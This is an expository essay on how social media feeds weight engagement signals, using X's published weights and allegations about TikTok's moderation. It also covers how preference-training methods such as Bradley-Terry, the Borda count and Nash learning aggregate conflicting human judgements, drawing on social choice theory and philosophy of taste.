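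X explains that a model called Phoenix, based on the technology behind the chatbot Grok, predicts the engagement probabilities and that the final score is a weighted combination of them. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author went through the August code with the help of AI, counts about sixty predictions for each post. The software gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows about 35. Some of the August weights were:

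| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.5 |
| Replying | 5 |
| Replying to an original post when author and reader follow each other | 20 |
| Copying the link | 20 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights multiply predictions about one reader, not counts of what other readers have done, so the many people who concluded from the last figure that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. If the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that a reader will report a post, the post loses 0.0234 points, which a 4.7 percent chance of a like would offset. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. According to JOPR, the code gives this as one reason the weights differ. A large weight therefore only partly reflects how much X cares about an action.

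X's staff write the weights into a configuration file as fixed numbers, so Phoenix learns the probabilities but not the weights applied to them. The staff revise these settings often. In July 2026, X began to favour replies from people a user already follows, as Moon (2026) reported in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads every release with an AI model, found that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged. The penalty for "not interested" therefore shrank relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times, because the weight of a like had risen to 0.708.

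Silent readers had little influence under the August weights. A reader would have to spend 125 seconds on a post to add as much to its score as a like that was certain to happen. Musk said in October that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) described the effect on users' feeds as uncertain. Even with better predictions, the weights would still limit silent readers' influence.

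X also adjusts the scores after adding them up. In the August code, an author's second post in the same feed kept 62.5 percent of its score and a third kept 43.75 percent. Scores were multiplied by 0.75 for posts by strangers and for replies and reposts from followed accounts. One filter removed certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian election law. These are editorial policies. Somebody at the company had to decide that variety was worth having, and the Brazilian standard came from a legislature. Many users would probably approve of a feed that is varied and puts friends before strangers, and X may have tested the numbers on users before choosing them.

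### TikTok and "not attractive subjects"

A company can also write a norm about people's looks into its ranking, and Kentucky accuses TikTok of doing so. The state sued in October 2024, alongside a dozen other states and Washington, DC, alleging that the app knowingly addicted young people. Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* explains that Kentucky had blacked out the passages in its complaint based on TikTok's internal documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the text underneath. A judge then sealed the complaint.

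According to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an internal TikTok report noted a high "volume of ... not attractive subjects" in For You, the app's main feed. The rest of the account comes from Kentucky, which says that TikTok responded by changing its algorithm to show fewer such people, and that it thereby "took active steps to promote a narrow beauty norm". Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024), in *States probed TikTok for years*, go further than the Associated Press and write in their own voice that "the app prioritizes beautiful people".

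The phrase "a narrow beauty norm" occurs in a TikTok document that, in Louisville Public Media's account, appears to be about the app's beauty filters. If so, it is evidence that staff worried about the filters, not that they described the change to the feed in those terms.

The published excerpts also leave out how TikTok decided who was unattractive, how many videos the change affected and how long it lasted. The company could have added a term to the weighted sum, removed candidates before ranking or given moderators an instruction. Each method would reflect different people's preferences, such as those of a panel of raters or a single manager.

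TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards for minors, such as default screen-time limits, but his published statement doesn't address the attractiveness claim. Kentucky asked the court for up to $2,000 per violation, an injunction and the profits from the alleged conduct. The three news reports date from the week of the filing, before TikTok had answered in court, and present the claim only as one party's allegation.

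Earlier, more direct evidence comes from *Invisible Censorship* (2020), an article for The Intercept in which Biddle, Ribeiro and Dias published the moderation rules that kept "ugly" faces out of the For You feed. The rules also excluded people with an abnormal body shape or too many wrinkles, and videos shot in shabby settings such as slums or houses with cracked walls. The stated reason was that such videos would be less attractive to new users.

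TikTok replied that most of the rules were no longer in use or had never been in place, and called them an early, blunt attempt to prevent bullying. That aim doesn't explain a rule about cracked walls. It is a more plausible reason for another set of rules, which the German news site Netzpolitik had reported in December 2019. Those rules limited the reach of videos by disabled people and others whom moderators considered likely targets of bullying.

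These rules imposed a taste in faces and houses on people who had no say in it. Replacing the moderators with a model trained on engagement would not necessarily have helped. If new users really did scroll past wrinkled faces and poor homes, the model could have learned to show them less often, with no written rule for anyone to leak.

### Why people click on things they don't want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan imagine a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad instead, the host would probably be right to offer more.

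Kleinberg and colleagues model a user scrolling through posts as having an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post, the impulsive side carries on to the next one with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay.

While still interested, the reflective side gets an average value v from each post. After each post, it stays interested with probability q. Every post also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. This gives:

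expected number of posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first part covers the posts the user wants on reflection, and the second covers those the user scrolls through after having had enough. If the expected benefit is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

With v = 2 and W = 1, the results look like this:

| Content | q | p | Posts viewed | Benefit |
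|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will put up with | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

A company that looks only at session length sees eight posts in both the second and third rows, although the user gets four times as much benefit from the second. If the company keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow longer until the benefit falls below zero and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some people use an app heavily and then delete their account.

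Removing everything moreish would be a mistake too, because content that appeals to impulse can also be good. Suppose the value of a post, v, rises with its moreishness, p, so that v = 2 + p. The user's benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is roughly 0.55 and a session lasts about six posts. A company maximizing session length would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last more than fourteen posts and the user gains nothing.

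In the model, the company wants its users to be happy, so the problem doesn't depend on greed. A volunteer who wrote a browser extension to reorder the feed for users' benefit would make the same error if they had only clicks to go on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of other data could help a platform learn what kind of content it is serving.

Theory cannot establish how much real scrolling resembles eating chips. The model also treats the preferences of the user's reflective side as her real ones, which is debatable. A woman who thinks she ought to read more foreign news but happily spends an hour watching gardening videos might not agree that the hour was wasted.

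### Asking users about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement to users' stated preferences. The study recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers also obtained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

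The researchers measured the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect and 0.5 as a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithm's feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
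| Anger expressed by authors, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all topics | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers, all topics | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm's feed than with the chronological one. But participants only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Time on the site was therefore a poor guide to people's stated preferences, at least for political tweets. The slight overall preference is still some evidence that engagement ranking gives people something they value.

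Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, they greatly reduced the hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

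A real platform can choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome. The participants were also younger than Twitter's users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent, against 43 percent in a national survey). Their feelings about opponents may not have lasted. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which ran for up to three months, found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on political polarization.

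Stated preferences can also mislead, because people may give the answer that sounds respectable. Platforms already use them a little, for instance by asking "How interested are you in this post?" and training a model to predict the replies. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts on seven large platforms, who agreed that such surveys can make users more likely to keep coming back. Far fewer people answer surveys than click, so rankings still rely mostly on engagement.

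### Does engagement count everyone?

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that a feed learns from everyone who uses it. LAION's beauty score depended heavily on a few hundred enthusiasts, whereas a platform has records from hundreds of millions of people, who don't have to fill in a form or write well. Each person gets a different feed, and no editor decides that gardening matters more than football. This is an advantage over a small panel of raters, particularly for people whose tastes an editor would look down on.

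X's configuration file contradicts the claim that no editor is involved. X predicts each user's behaviour individually but applies the same basic weights to everyone. If one user replies mainly to friends and another mainly to people she can't stand, X counts a likely reply in favour of a post for both of them.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found signs that this matters. They collected the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring. They compared these with the values each user said they held, on a scale from −1 (a complete reversal) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

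People's values matched posts from the accounts they followed moderately well (0.30), but their match with the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts was negative (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose match was very slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Likes and reposts fitted people's values in both parties, but replies had almost no relation to them, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people often reply in order to argue, and that the algorithm then shows them more posts they will argue with. They haven't tested this causally, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of the engagement they recorded. They also cite X's 2023 documentation, in which a reply counted up to 27 times as much as a like. By August 2026 a reply usually counted 10 times as much, although the figure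 was 40 for original posts by mutual followers.

In the same study, 1,023 participants viewed posts 31,536 times over 24 hours. The researchers could analyse 961 likes, reposts and replies, about three for every hundred views, which came from just 149 people. Most participants gave no sign of their preferences that day except by viewing posts. A model can still make predictions for them from viewing time and older behaviour, but it presumably has to rely more on patterns learned from people who click a lot.

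Engagement also leaves out the preferences of people who have stopped using the service, perhaps because they disliked it, and of the people shown in posts, who may care a great deal about how a feed treats wrinkled faces.

X itself has begun to discount some behaviour. According to Mick, it now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, and its documentation says predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. Mick could not confirm from the public code that the rule was fully active. The rule is sensible, but it means X's staff decide which replies are genuine.

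A feed can also change the preferences it measures. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions in a conservative direction. The shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. If those users later click on more conservative posts, their clicks partly reflect what X showed them earlier.

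People can't click on posts they never see, so authors whom the system rarely shows have little chance to prove that people would like them. X tries to fix this by giving some new posts a trial. In the August code, a post by someone with fewer than 1,000 followers could move up to around fifteenth place in a stranger's feed. Mick reports that by December the trial was open to accounts with up to 50,000 followers, but X offered each post only to people who read its language. A post's chances then depend on how those strangers react.

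## Combining judgements that conflict

X's formula adds up one reader's predicted actions, so every reader gets a different feed. A developer who wants a single score for everybody has to combine the judgements of people who may want opposite things.

Suppose a company asks 100 raters to give each of three front yards a score out of 10: a clipped lawn, a meadow, and a mixed yard with a small lawn inside a deep border of native plants. Sixty raters prefer lawns and 40 prefer meadows, and everyone within a group gives the same scores.

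| Yard | Score from each of 60 lawn raters | Score from each of 40 meadow raters | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 9 | 1 | 5.8 |
| Mixed yard | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Meadow | 2 | 10 | 5.2 |

### Five rules and two winners

The company could use any of these aggregation rules:

- Mean: average each yard's scores and choose the highest average.
- First choices: count how many raters like each yard best.
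- Pairwise majority: hold a vote between every two yards and choose the one that wins all its votes, if there is one.
- Borda count: have each rater give 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last, then add up the points.
- Maximin: find the score each yard gets from the group that likes it least, and choose the yard for which that score is highest.

The mixed yard has the highest mean score. It also wins under maximin, because its lowest group score is 7, compared with 2 for the meadow and 1 for the lawn. The lawn wins under the other three rules. It has 60 first choices, beats each of the other yards 60 votes to 40, and gets 120 Borda points to the mixed yard's 100 and the meadow's 80.

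Both results are defensible. Most raters like the lawn best, and counting first choices treats all raters equally. But replacing the mixed yard with the lawn would raise 60 people's ratings by two points each and lower 40 people's by six points each.

The result also depends on whom the company recruits. If p is the share of lawn raters on the panel, the lawn's mean score is 1 + 8p and the meadow's is 10 − 8p. The lawn therefore scores higher than the mixed yard when lawn raters make up more than 75 percent of the panel, and the meadow does when they make up less than 37.5 percent.

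| Rule | Winner with 30 lawn raters in 100 | With 60 | With 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Meadow | Mixed yard | Lawn |
| First choices, pairwise majority or Borda count | Meadow | Lawn | Lawn |
| Maximin | Mixed yard | Mixed yard | Mixed yard |

Maximin gives the same answer whatever the sizes of the groups, but only if the company has recruited people from both groups and knows which group each person belongs to. It can also give a few people enormous influence. With 99 lawn raters and one meadow rater, the mixed yard would still win, and 99 people would each give up two points to spare one person a loss of six.

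### Turning choices into scores

Developers of chatbots and image generators often have no scores to average, because they ask raters to choose between two outputs. They usually convert the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score r and assumes that:

probability that A beats B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

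Two options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that leads by 1 wins 73 percent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88 percent. An algorithm adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. In most reward models, a neural network calculates the scores.

If the 100 raters always choose the yard they scored higher, the lawn beats each of the other yards 60 percent of the time, and the mixed yard beats the meadow equally often. The best-fitting scores are about 0.27 for the lawn, 0 for the mixed yard and −0.27 for the meadow. Under these scores, the lawn would beat the mixed yard 57 percent of the time and the meadow 63 percent. The scores can't reproduce all three 60 percent results because the gap between the lawn and the meadow must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps.

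These scores describe a person who slightly prefers lawns and doesn't care much about yards. None of the 100 raters is like that. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person implied by such a fit a "mythical" user. The fit treats conflicting choices as random errors around one shared taste, so it counts the 40 meadow raters' choices as errors by people who slightly prefer lawns.

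### The Borda count inside preference training

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a mixed population ranks the options by Borda count. They define an option's Borda count as its average chance of beating the others, which gives the same order as the points system. For the yards, the averages are 60, 50 and 40 percent.

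At the best fit, the average win rate that the model predicts for each option equals the recorded one. An option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the recorded win rates must put the options in the same order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, traces the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

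The theorem assumes that raters supply unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, and that the model can give any option any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that there is always exactly one best fit. Real training only approximates these conditions. If the developer shows some options more often than others, the fit follows a weighted Borda count, in which beating a frequently shown option matters more.

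The Borda order matches the order of the means under certain conditions, the main one being that people's disagreement has the same pattern for every option. The ratings of the yards are far from meeting that condition, since the raters all agree about the mixed yard but are split over the lawn.

Comparisons can also omit information that the mean depends on. Suppose the meadow raters had given the lawn a 6 instead of a 1. They would still have ranked it last, so every comparison would have come out the same. But the lawn's mean would have been 7.8, the highest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of the means.

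The researchers illustrate the danger with an imaginary chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their choices train the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves them a little time but may seriously harm a poorer student who needs the information. But the researchers also warn that a system that gave full weight to strong feelings could end up serving the people with the most extreme preferences.

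Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring widely acceptable options over divisive ones, which its critics regard as a bias towards blandness. This tendency doesn't help the mixed yard here, because the rankings show only that it is everyone's second choice, not that everyone gave it a 7. If 11 of the raters who ranked the lawn first had swapped it with the mixed yard, the mixed yard would have won by 111 points to 109.

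The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates, which is harder to defend. Suppose the company adds two near-copies of the meadow, and everyone likes them slightly less than the original. With five yards, a first choice earns 4 points and a last choice none. The lawn gets 240 points, the mixed yard 220 and the original meadow 280. The original meadow now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about the three original yards.

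Near-duplicate answers are common in AI training because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Somebody still has to decide how to measure similarity, which for yards could mean deciding whether two meadows with different grasses are the same design.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many pairwise votes they win. The lawn would then win even with the extra meadows, because it beats every other yard by 60 to 40. But this method discards the size of each majority, so a split of 51 to 49 counts the same as a unanimous vote.

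### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient if one rule avoided all these problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings can do so. His theorem applies to two or more people ranking three or more options. No rule for turning their rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions, most of which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out in similar terms:

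- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B, and not on any other option. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
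- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always become the group's preferences whatever the others want.

The Borda count violates independence, as the extra meadows showed. Pairwise majority voting satisfies independence but may not produce a consistent ranking. For example, a third of raters might rank the yards lawn, mixed, meadow; another third mixed, meadow, lawn; and the rest meadow, lawn, mixed. Then two thirds prefer the lawn to the mixed yard, two thirds prefer the mixed yard to the meadow, and two thirds prefer the meadow to the lawn.

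*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. This result must depend on how varied the raters' preferences are, because with only the two kinds of rater in the yard example, adding more people would never create a cycle.

With only two options, majority rule meets every condition in Arrow's theorem. With three or more, a developer has to give up at least one condition, but that doesn't make every rule equally bad or group decisions impossible. Reasonable rules can then disagree completely. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each put a different option first.

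### Is one person's 9 the same as another's?

The theorem assumes that people submit only rankings. Scores out of 10 also show how strongly people feel, and averaging them satisfies the other conditions. It produces a consistent order, respects unanimity, has no dictator, and orders any two yards using only the scores for those two. This assumes that people's scores for a yard stay the same when other yards are added, which was doubtful for the photography contest voters whose average ratings helped train LAION's beauty predictor.

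The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when each person's scores measure how strong their own preferences are, if those scores can't be compared with anyone else's. Averaging avoids the theorem because it treats a point from one rater as equal to a point from another.

In the yard example, moving from the mixed yard to the lawn raises the lawn raters' total score by 120 points and lowers the meadow raters' by 240. The mixed yard therefore gives higher mean satisfaction as long as a lawn rater's point represents less than twice as much satisfaction as a meadow rater's. If the meadow raters use the whole scale for mild likes and dislikes, the lawn might be the better choice, but the scores don't show how much satisfaction a point represents. Maximin has a related problem, because it assumes that a 1 from one group is worse than a 2 from the other.

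Arrow thought that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Economists often use "utility" to mean how much a person values something. Sen replied that a planner judging what is best for a society may need such comparisons, and may have to base them on more than preferences, such as what people are able to do. Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that interpersonal comparisons are also legitimate in the study of voting.

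Sen's position fits everyday practice better. A family choosing a restaurant will usually give more weight to the child who hates fish than to the one who slightly prefers it. But such comparisons are easier to make about people one knows than about anonymous raters.

### How much satisfaction preference training can lose

If comparisons between people do make sense, researchers can calculate how far a method falls short of the best possible average. Gölz and colleagues call this shortfall distortion:

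distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

Choosing the lawn gives a distortion of 7 / 5.8, or about 1.21. A method's overall distortion is the highest value it could produce for any population.

The size of that worst case depends on how consistent raters are. Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each rater follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which a number β sets how reliably people pick the option they like more. At β = 5, a lawn rater picks the lawn over the mixed yard only 73 percent of the time, because their utilities differ by only 0.2. A meadow rater, with a gap of 0.6, picks the mixed yard 95 percent of the time. Across all raters, the lawn beats the mixed yard in only 46 percent of comparisons, and the mixed yard gets the highest Bradley-Terry score. The lawn raters' inconsistent choices partly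 reflect how weak their preference is. At β = 10 they choose more consistently, and the lawn comes first again.

Some loss is still unavoidable. If each rater makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who love one option and care about nothing else, and a majority who mildly prefer everything else to it. They balance the two groups so that every comparison splits evenly. The minority's favourite has by far the highest average utility, but the data don't distinguish it from the other options.

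Ordinary preference training can do worse than this limit. In the simplest setting, its distortion is at most the square of the figure above, or about 6.4 at β = 5. Developers usually keep the trained model close to an earlier version of itself, and with that restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The scores may fit comparisons with one popular option well but be inaccurate for two others that raters seldom saw together. If the restriction stops the model from producing the popular option, it has to choose between the other two using those inaccurate scores.

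An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee with or without the restriction. It looks for a mixture of outputs that no other mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. When preferences form a cycle, it spreads its outputs over several options, but if one option beats all the others, it always produces that one. With perfectly consistent raters it would choose the lawn every time, so the better guarantee wouldn't help the meadow raters.

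These bounds describe worst-case populations and assume that everyone has the same β. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured losses using real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, trained several methods on the comparisons and tested them on ratings they had held back. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise, they compared what the group received with the best single mix of coffees for that group.

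Nash learning for the whole population gave the worst-served group an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees equally often with no learning. Learning one mix for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. A method that took account of people's groups reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08. The researchers chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the data, so they call the study exploratory. Even so, it shows that a better average can leave some groups worse off than random service would, even when people's disagreements about a product are fairly ordinary.

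Gölz and colleagues add that public chatbot leaderboards use the same Bradley-Terry calculation. The top model may therefore be less useful to the average user than one ranked below it, and the order can depend on which models the site pairs.

### When raters agree and the model does not

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley-Terry training, and a broad family of similar methods, can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A to B. Their result applies to reward models that score an option as a weighted sum of its features, which is the form LAION used.

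The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, and neither does Bradley-Terry training when each option can have any score. Reversals can arise when one set of feature weights has to serve for every comparison. The fit depends most on comparisons that are numerous or involve large differences in features. Changing the weights to correct one unanimous pair may worsen the fit to the others, so the algorithm leaves the pair in the wrong order.

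The same methods can also fail a test called pairwise majority consistency, which requires training to produce the ranking whose order a majority supports for every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that passes both tests. They also proved that no rule for weighted sums can always respect unanimity if it uses only the winner of each majority vote, so taking majority votes before training doesn't solve the problem.

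Their theorem shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur. In most large reward models, training adjusts the features as well as the weights, which gives the models more freedom to get a unanimous pair right, but Halpern and colleagues report a later proof that more flexible models can fail too. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a method for weighted sums that failed both tests less often than Bradley-Terry training did, on both real and artificial data.

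### Choosing a rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. They expect this to make systems fairer and more widely accepted, and to bring in considerations that a narrow panel would miss. No rule for combining answers has every desirable property, so developers still have to choose one themselves, but they can use the theory to identify what each rule lacks before anyone trains a model.

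Developers can implement such a choice with the training objectives in *Differential Voting* (2026), which reproduce different voting rules, including Copeland's and Kemeny's. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. A company that keeps the standard objective has also chosen a rule, even if nobody discussed it.

A good rule for combining judgements can't make up for an unrepresentative panel or for answers that reveal little about what raters prefer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a model trained on the pooled answers of unrepresentative contractors does not optimize society's preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters' choices reflect stable preferences, while others reflect weak ones or none, and that developers have no good way to tell them apart.

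Raters may also exaggerate if they care about the result. If each lawn rater gave the mixed yard a 4 instead of a 7, its mean would fall to 5.2 and the lawn would win. Conitzer and colleagues note that the median, the middle score when scores are put in order, resists some kinds of exaggeration. But the median favors the lawn even without exaggeration, with a 9 for the lawn and a 7 for the mixed yard.

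*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give nobody a reason to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and follows that person's preference. Here it would choose the lawn 60 percent of the time and the meadow 40 percent, for an average score of 5.56, which is lower than always choosing the lawn. Preventing lies probably matters less with paid raters, who have little stake in the outcome, than in a public consultation about a neighbourhood's own streets.

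Collecting slightly more information from each rater may help more than changing the rule. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two yards can look the same as one that is evenly split between people who love and hate them. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons from the same person can be enough to distinguish these populations, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an option's features. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. For the yards, the company could ask for scores and keep all of them instead of only the average.

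## Which preferences ought to count

A rule for combining preferences doesn't determine which ones to combine. A company could give more weight to people who know a lot about gardens, or to people who have to live with the result. It could also discount tastes that people formed under pressure.

### Better and worse taste

Relativists about taste hold that "the meadow is beautiful" can be true only relative to the standards of some person or group, so two neighbours can disagree about a meadow without either being mistaken. This does not imply that everyone's taste should count equally, though people sometimes think it does. If no taste is better than any other, a company has no aesthetic reason to prefer either an expert's rating or an average, so the case for counting people equally has to rest on fairness.

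In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argued against a view much like relativism, that beauty exists only in the mind and so a thousand people can have a thousand different feelings about one object and all be right. He pointed out that nobody accepts this in extreme cases. Someone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as foolish as someone who thought a molehill was as high as Tenerife.

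Hume's explanation is that some people perceive more than others. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a barrel of wine. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong. He concludes that good critics need sound sense, delicate perception, practice, experience comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. For Hume, the standard of taste is whatever such critics agree on.

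Expertise helps with some of the work that raters do. A botanist may recognize a planned mixture of prairie grasses where a passer-by sees weeds, and she can prove it by naming the plants. Someone who has examined thousands of generated portraits will notice waxy skin that a hurried rater misses.

One objection to Hume's account is that it is circular, because it takes good taste to recognize a good critic. Hume replied that whether someone has the qualities of a good critic is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. His reply is convincing for practice, which a company can check, but less so for delicacy, because there is seldom independent evidence that someone has detected what others missed.

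He also thought that the best critics would still disagree. Temperament, age and the customs of a country produce differences that are "entirely blameless on both sides". A reader might love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. Two neighbours' disagreement over a lawn or a meadow looks like a difference of this kind if both know both sorts of garden well. A company can therefore cite Hume to justify using experienced raters to find faults, but not to justify letting them choose between blameless tastes for everyone else.

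### Taste and social rank

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that good taste was a matter of perception. *Distinction* (1979) draws on surveys from the 1960s that asked 1,217 people in France, among other things, which subjects would make a beautiful photograph. Working-class people tended to choose a sunset or a first communion. People with the most education were more likely to find those trite and to say that tree bark or cabbages could be beautiful. Bourdieu argued that people learn such tastes at home and at school, then treat their taste as a natural gift that sets them above others. Practice and comparison, two of the qualities Hume expects of a good critic, take time and money.

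A city that hired ecologists to replace inspectors who prefer lawns might be exchanging one class's taste for another's. The city may have good environmental reasons for the change, but it should give those reasons rather than present the ecologists' taste as superior.

The philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer extends the criticism to gender, nation and race in *Gender and Aesthetics* (2004). She argues that when people with cultural authority propose a universal standard, their own preferences become the standard for everyone. Hume, for example, wrote that even the coarsest painting would fill "the mind of a peasant or Indian" with admiration. This remark fits badly with his advice that critics should not condemn foreign works by the customs of their own country.

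Goree, Khoo and Crandall, in *Correct for Whom?* (2023), looked for such bias in a collection of photographs with published average beauty scores. They asked 165 people in the United States which photograph in each of a series of pairs they enjoyed more, with the option of no clear preference. The published scores predicted 42.7 percent of the answers, compared with about a third for guessing. This figure ranged from 28.75 to 57.5 percent across participants. The researchers conclude that the scores represent some people's tastes significantly better than others'.

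That conclusion is too strong. With only 80 pairs per person, the figures for 165 people would vary about that much by chance even if the scores suited everyone equally. Age, gender, race, education and first language did not predict whose answers the scores matched, although most participants came from one university's mailing list. The study shows that an average score is a poor guide to what individuals enjoy, but it does little to confirm or refute Korsmeyer's claim about whose preferences become the standard.

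### Who has standing

People have standing if they have a claim to have their preferences counted at all. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe two answers to the question of who has standing. Under direct alignment, a system pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effect on others. Under social alignment, it considers the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example is a man who builds a feed to maximize engagement, finds that it greatly increases political polarization, and leaves it running. The feed is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but it isn't socially aligned.

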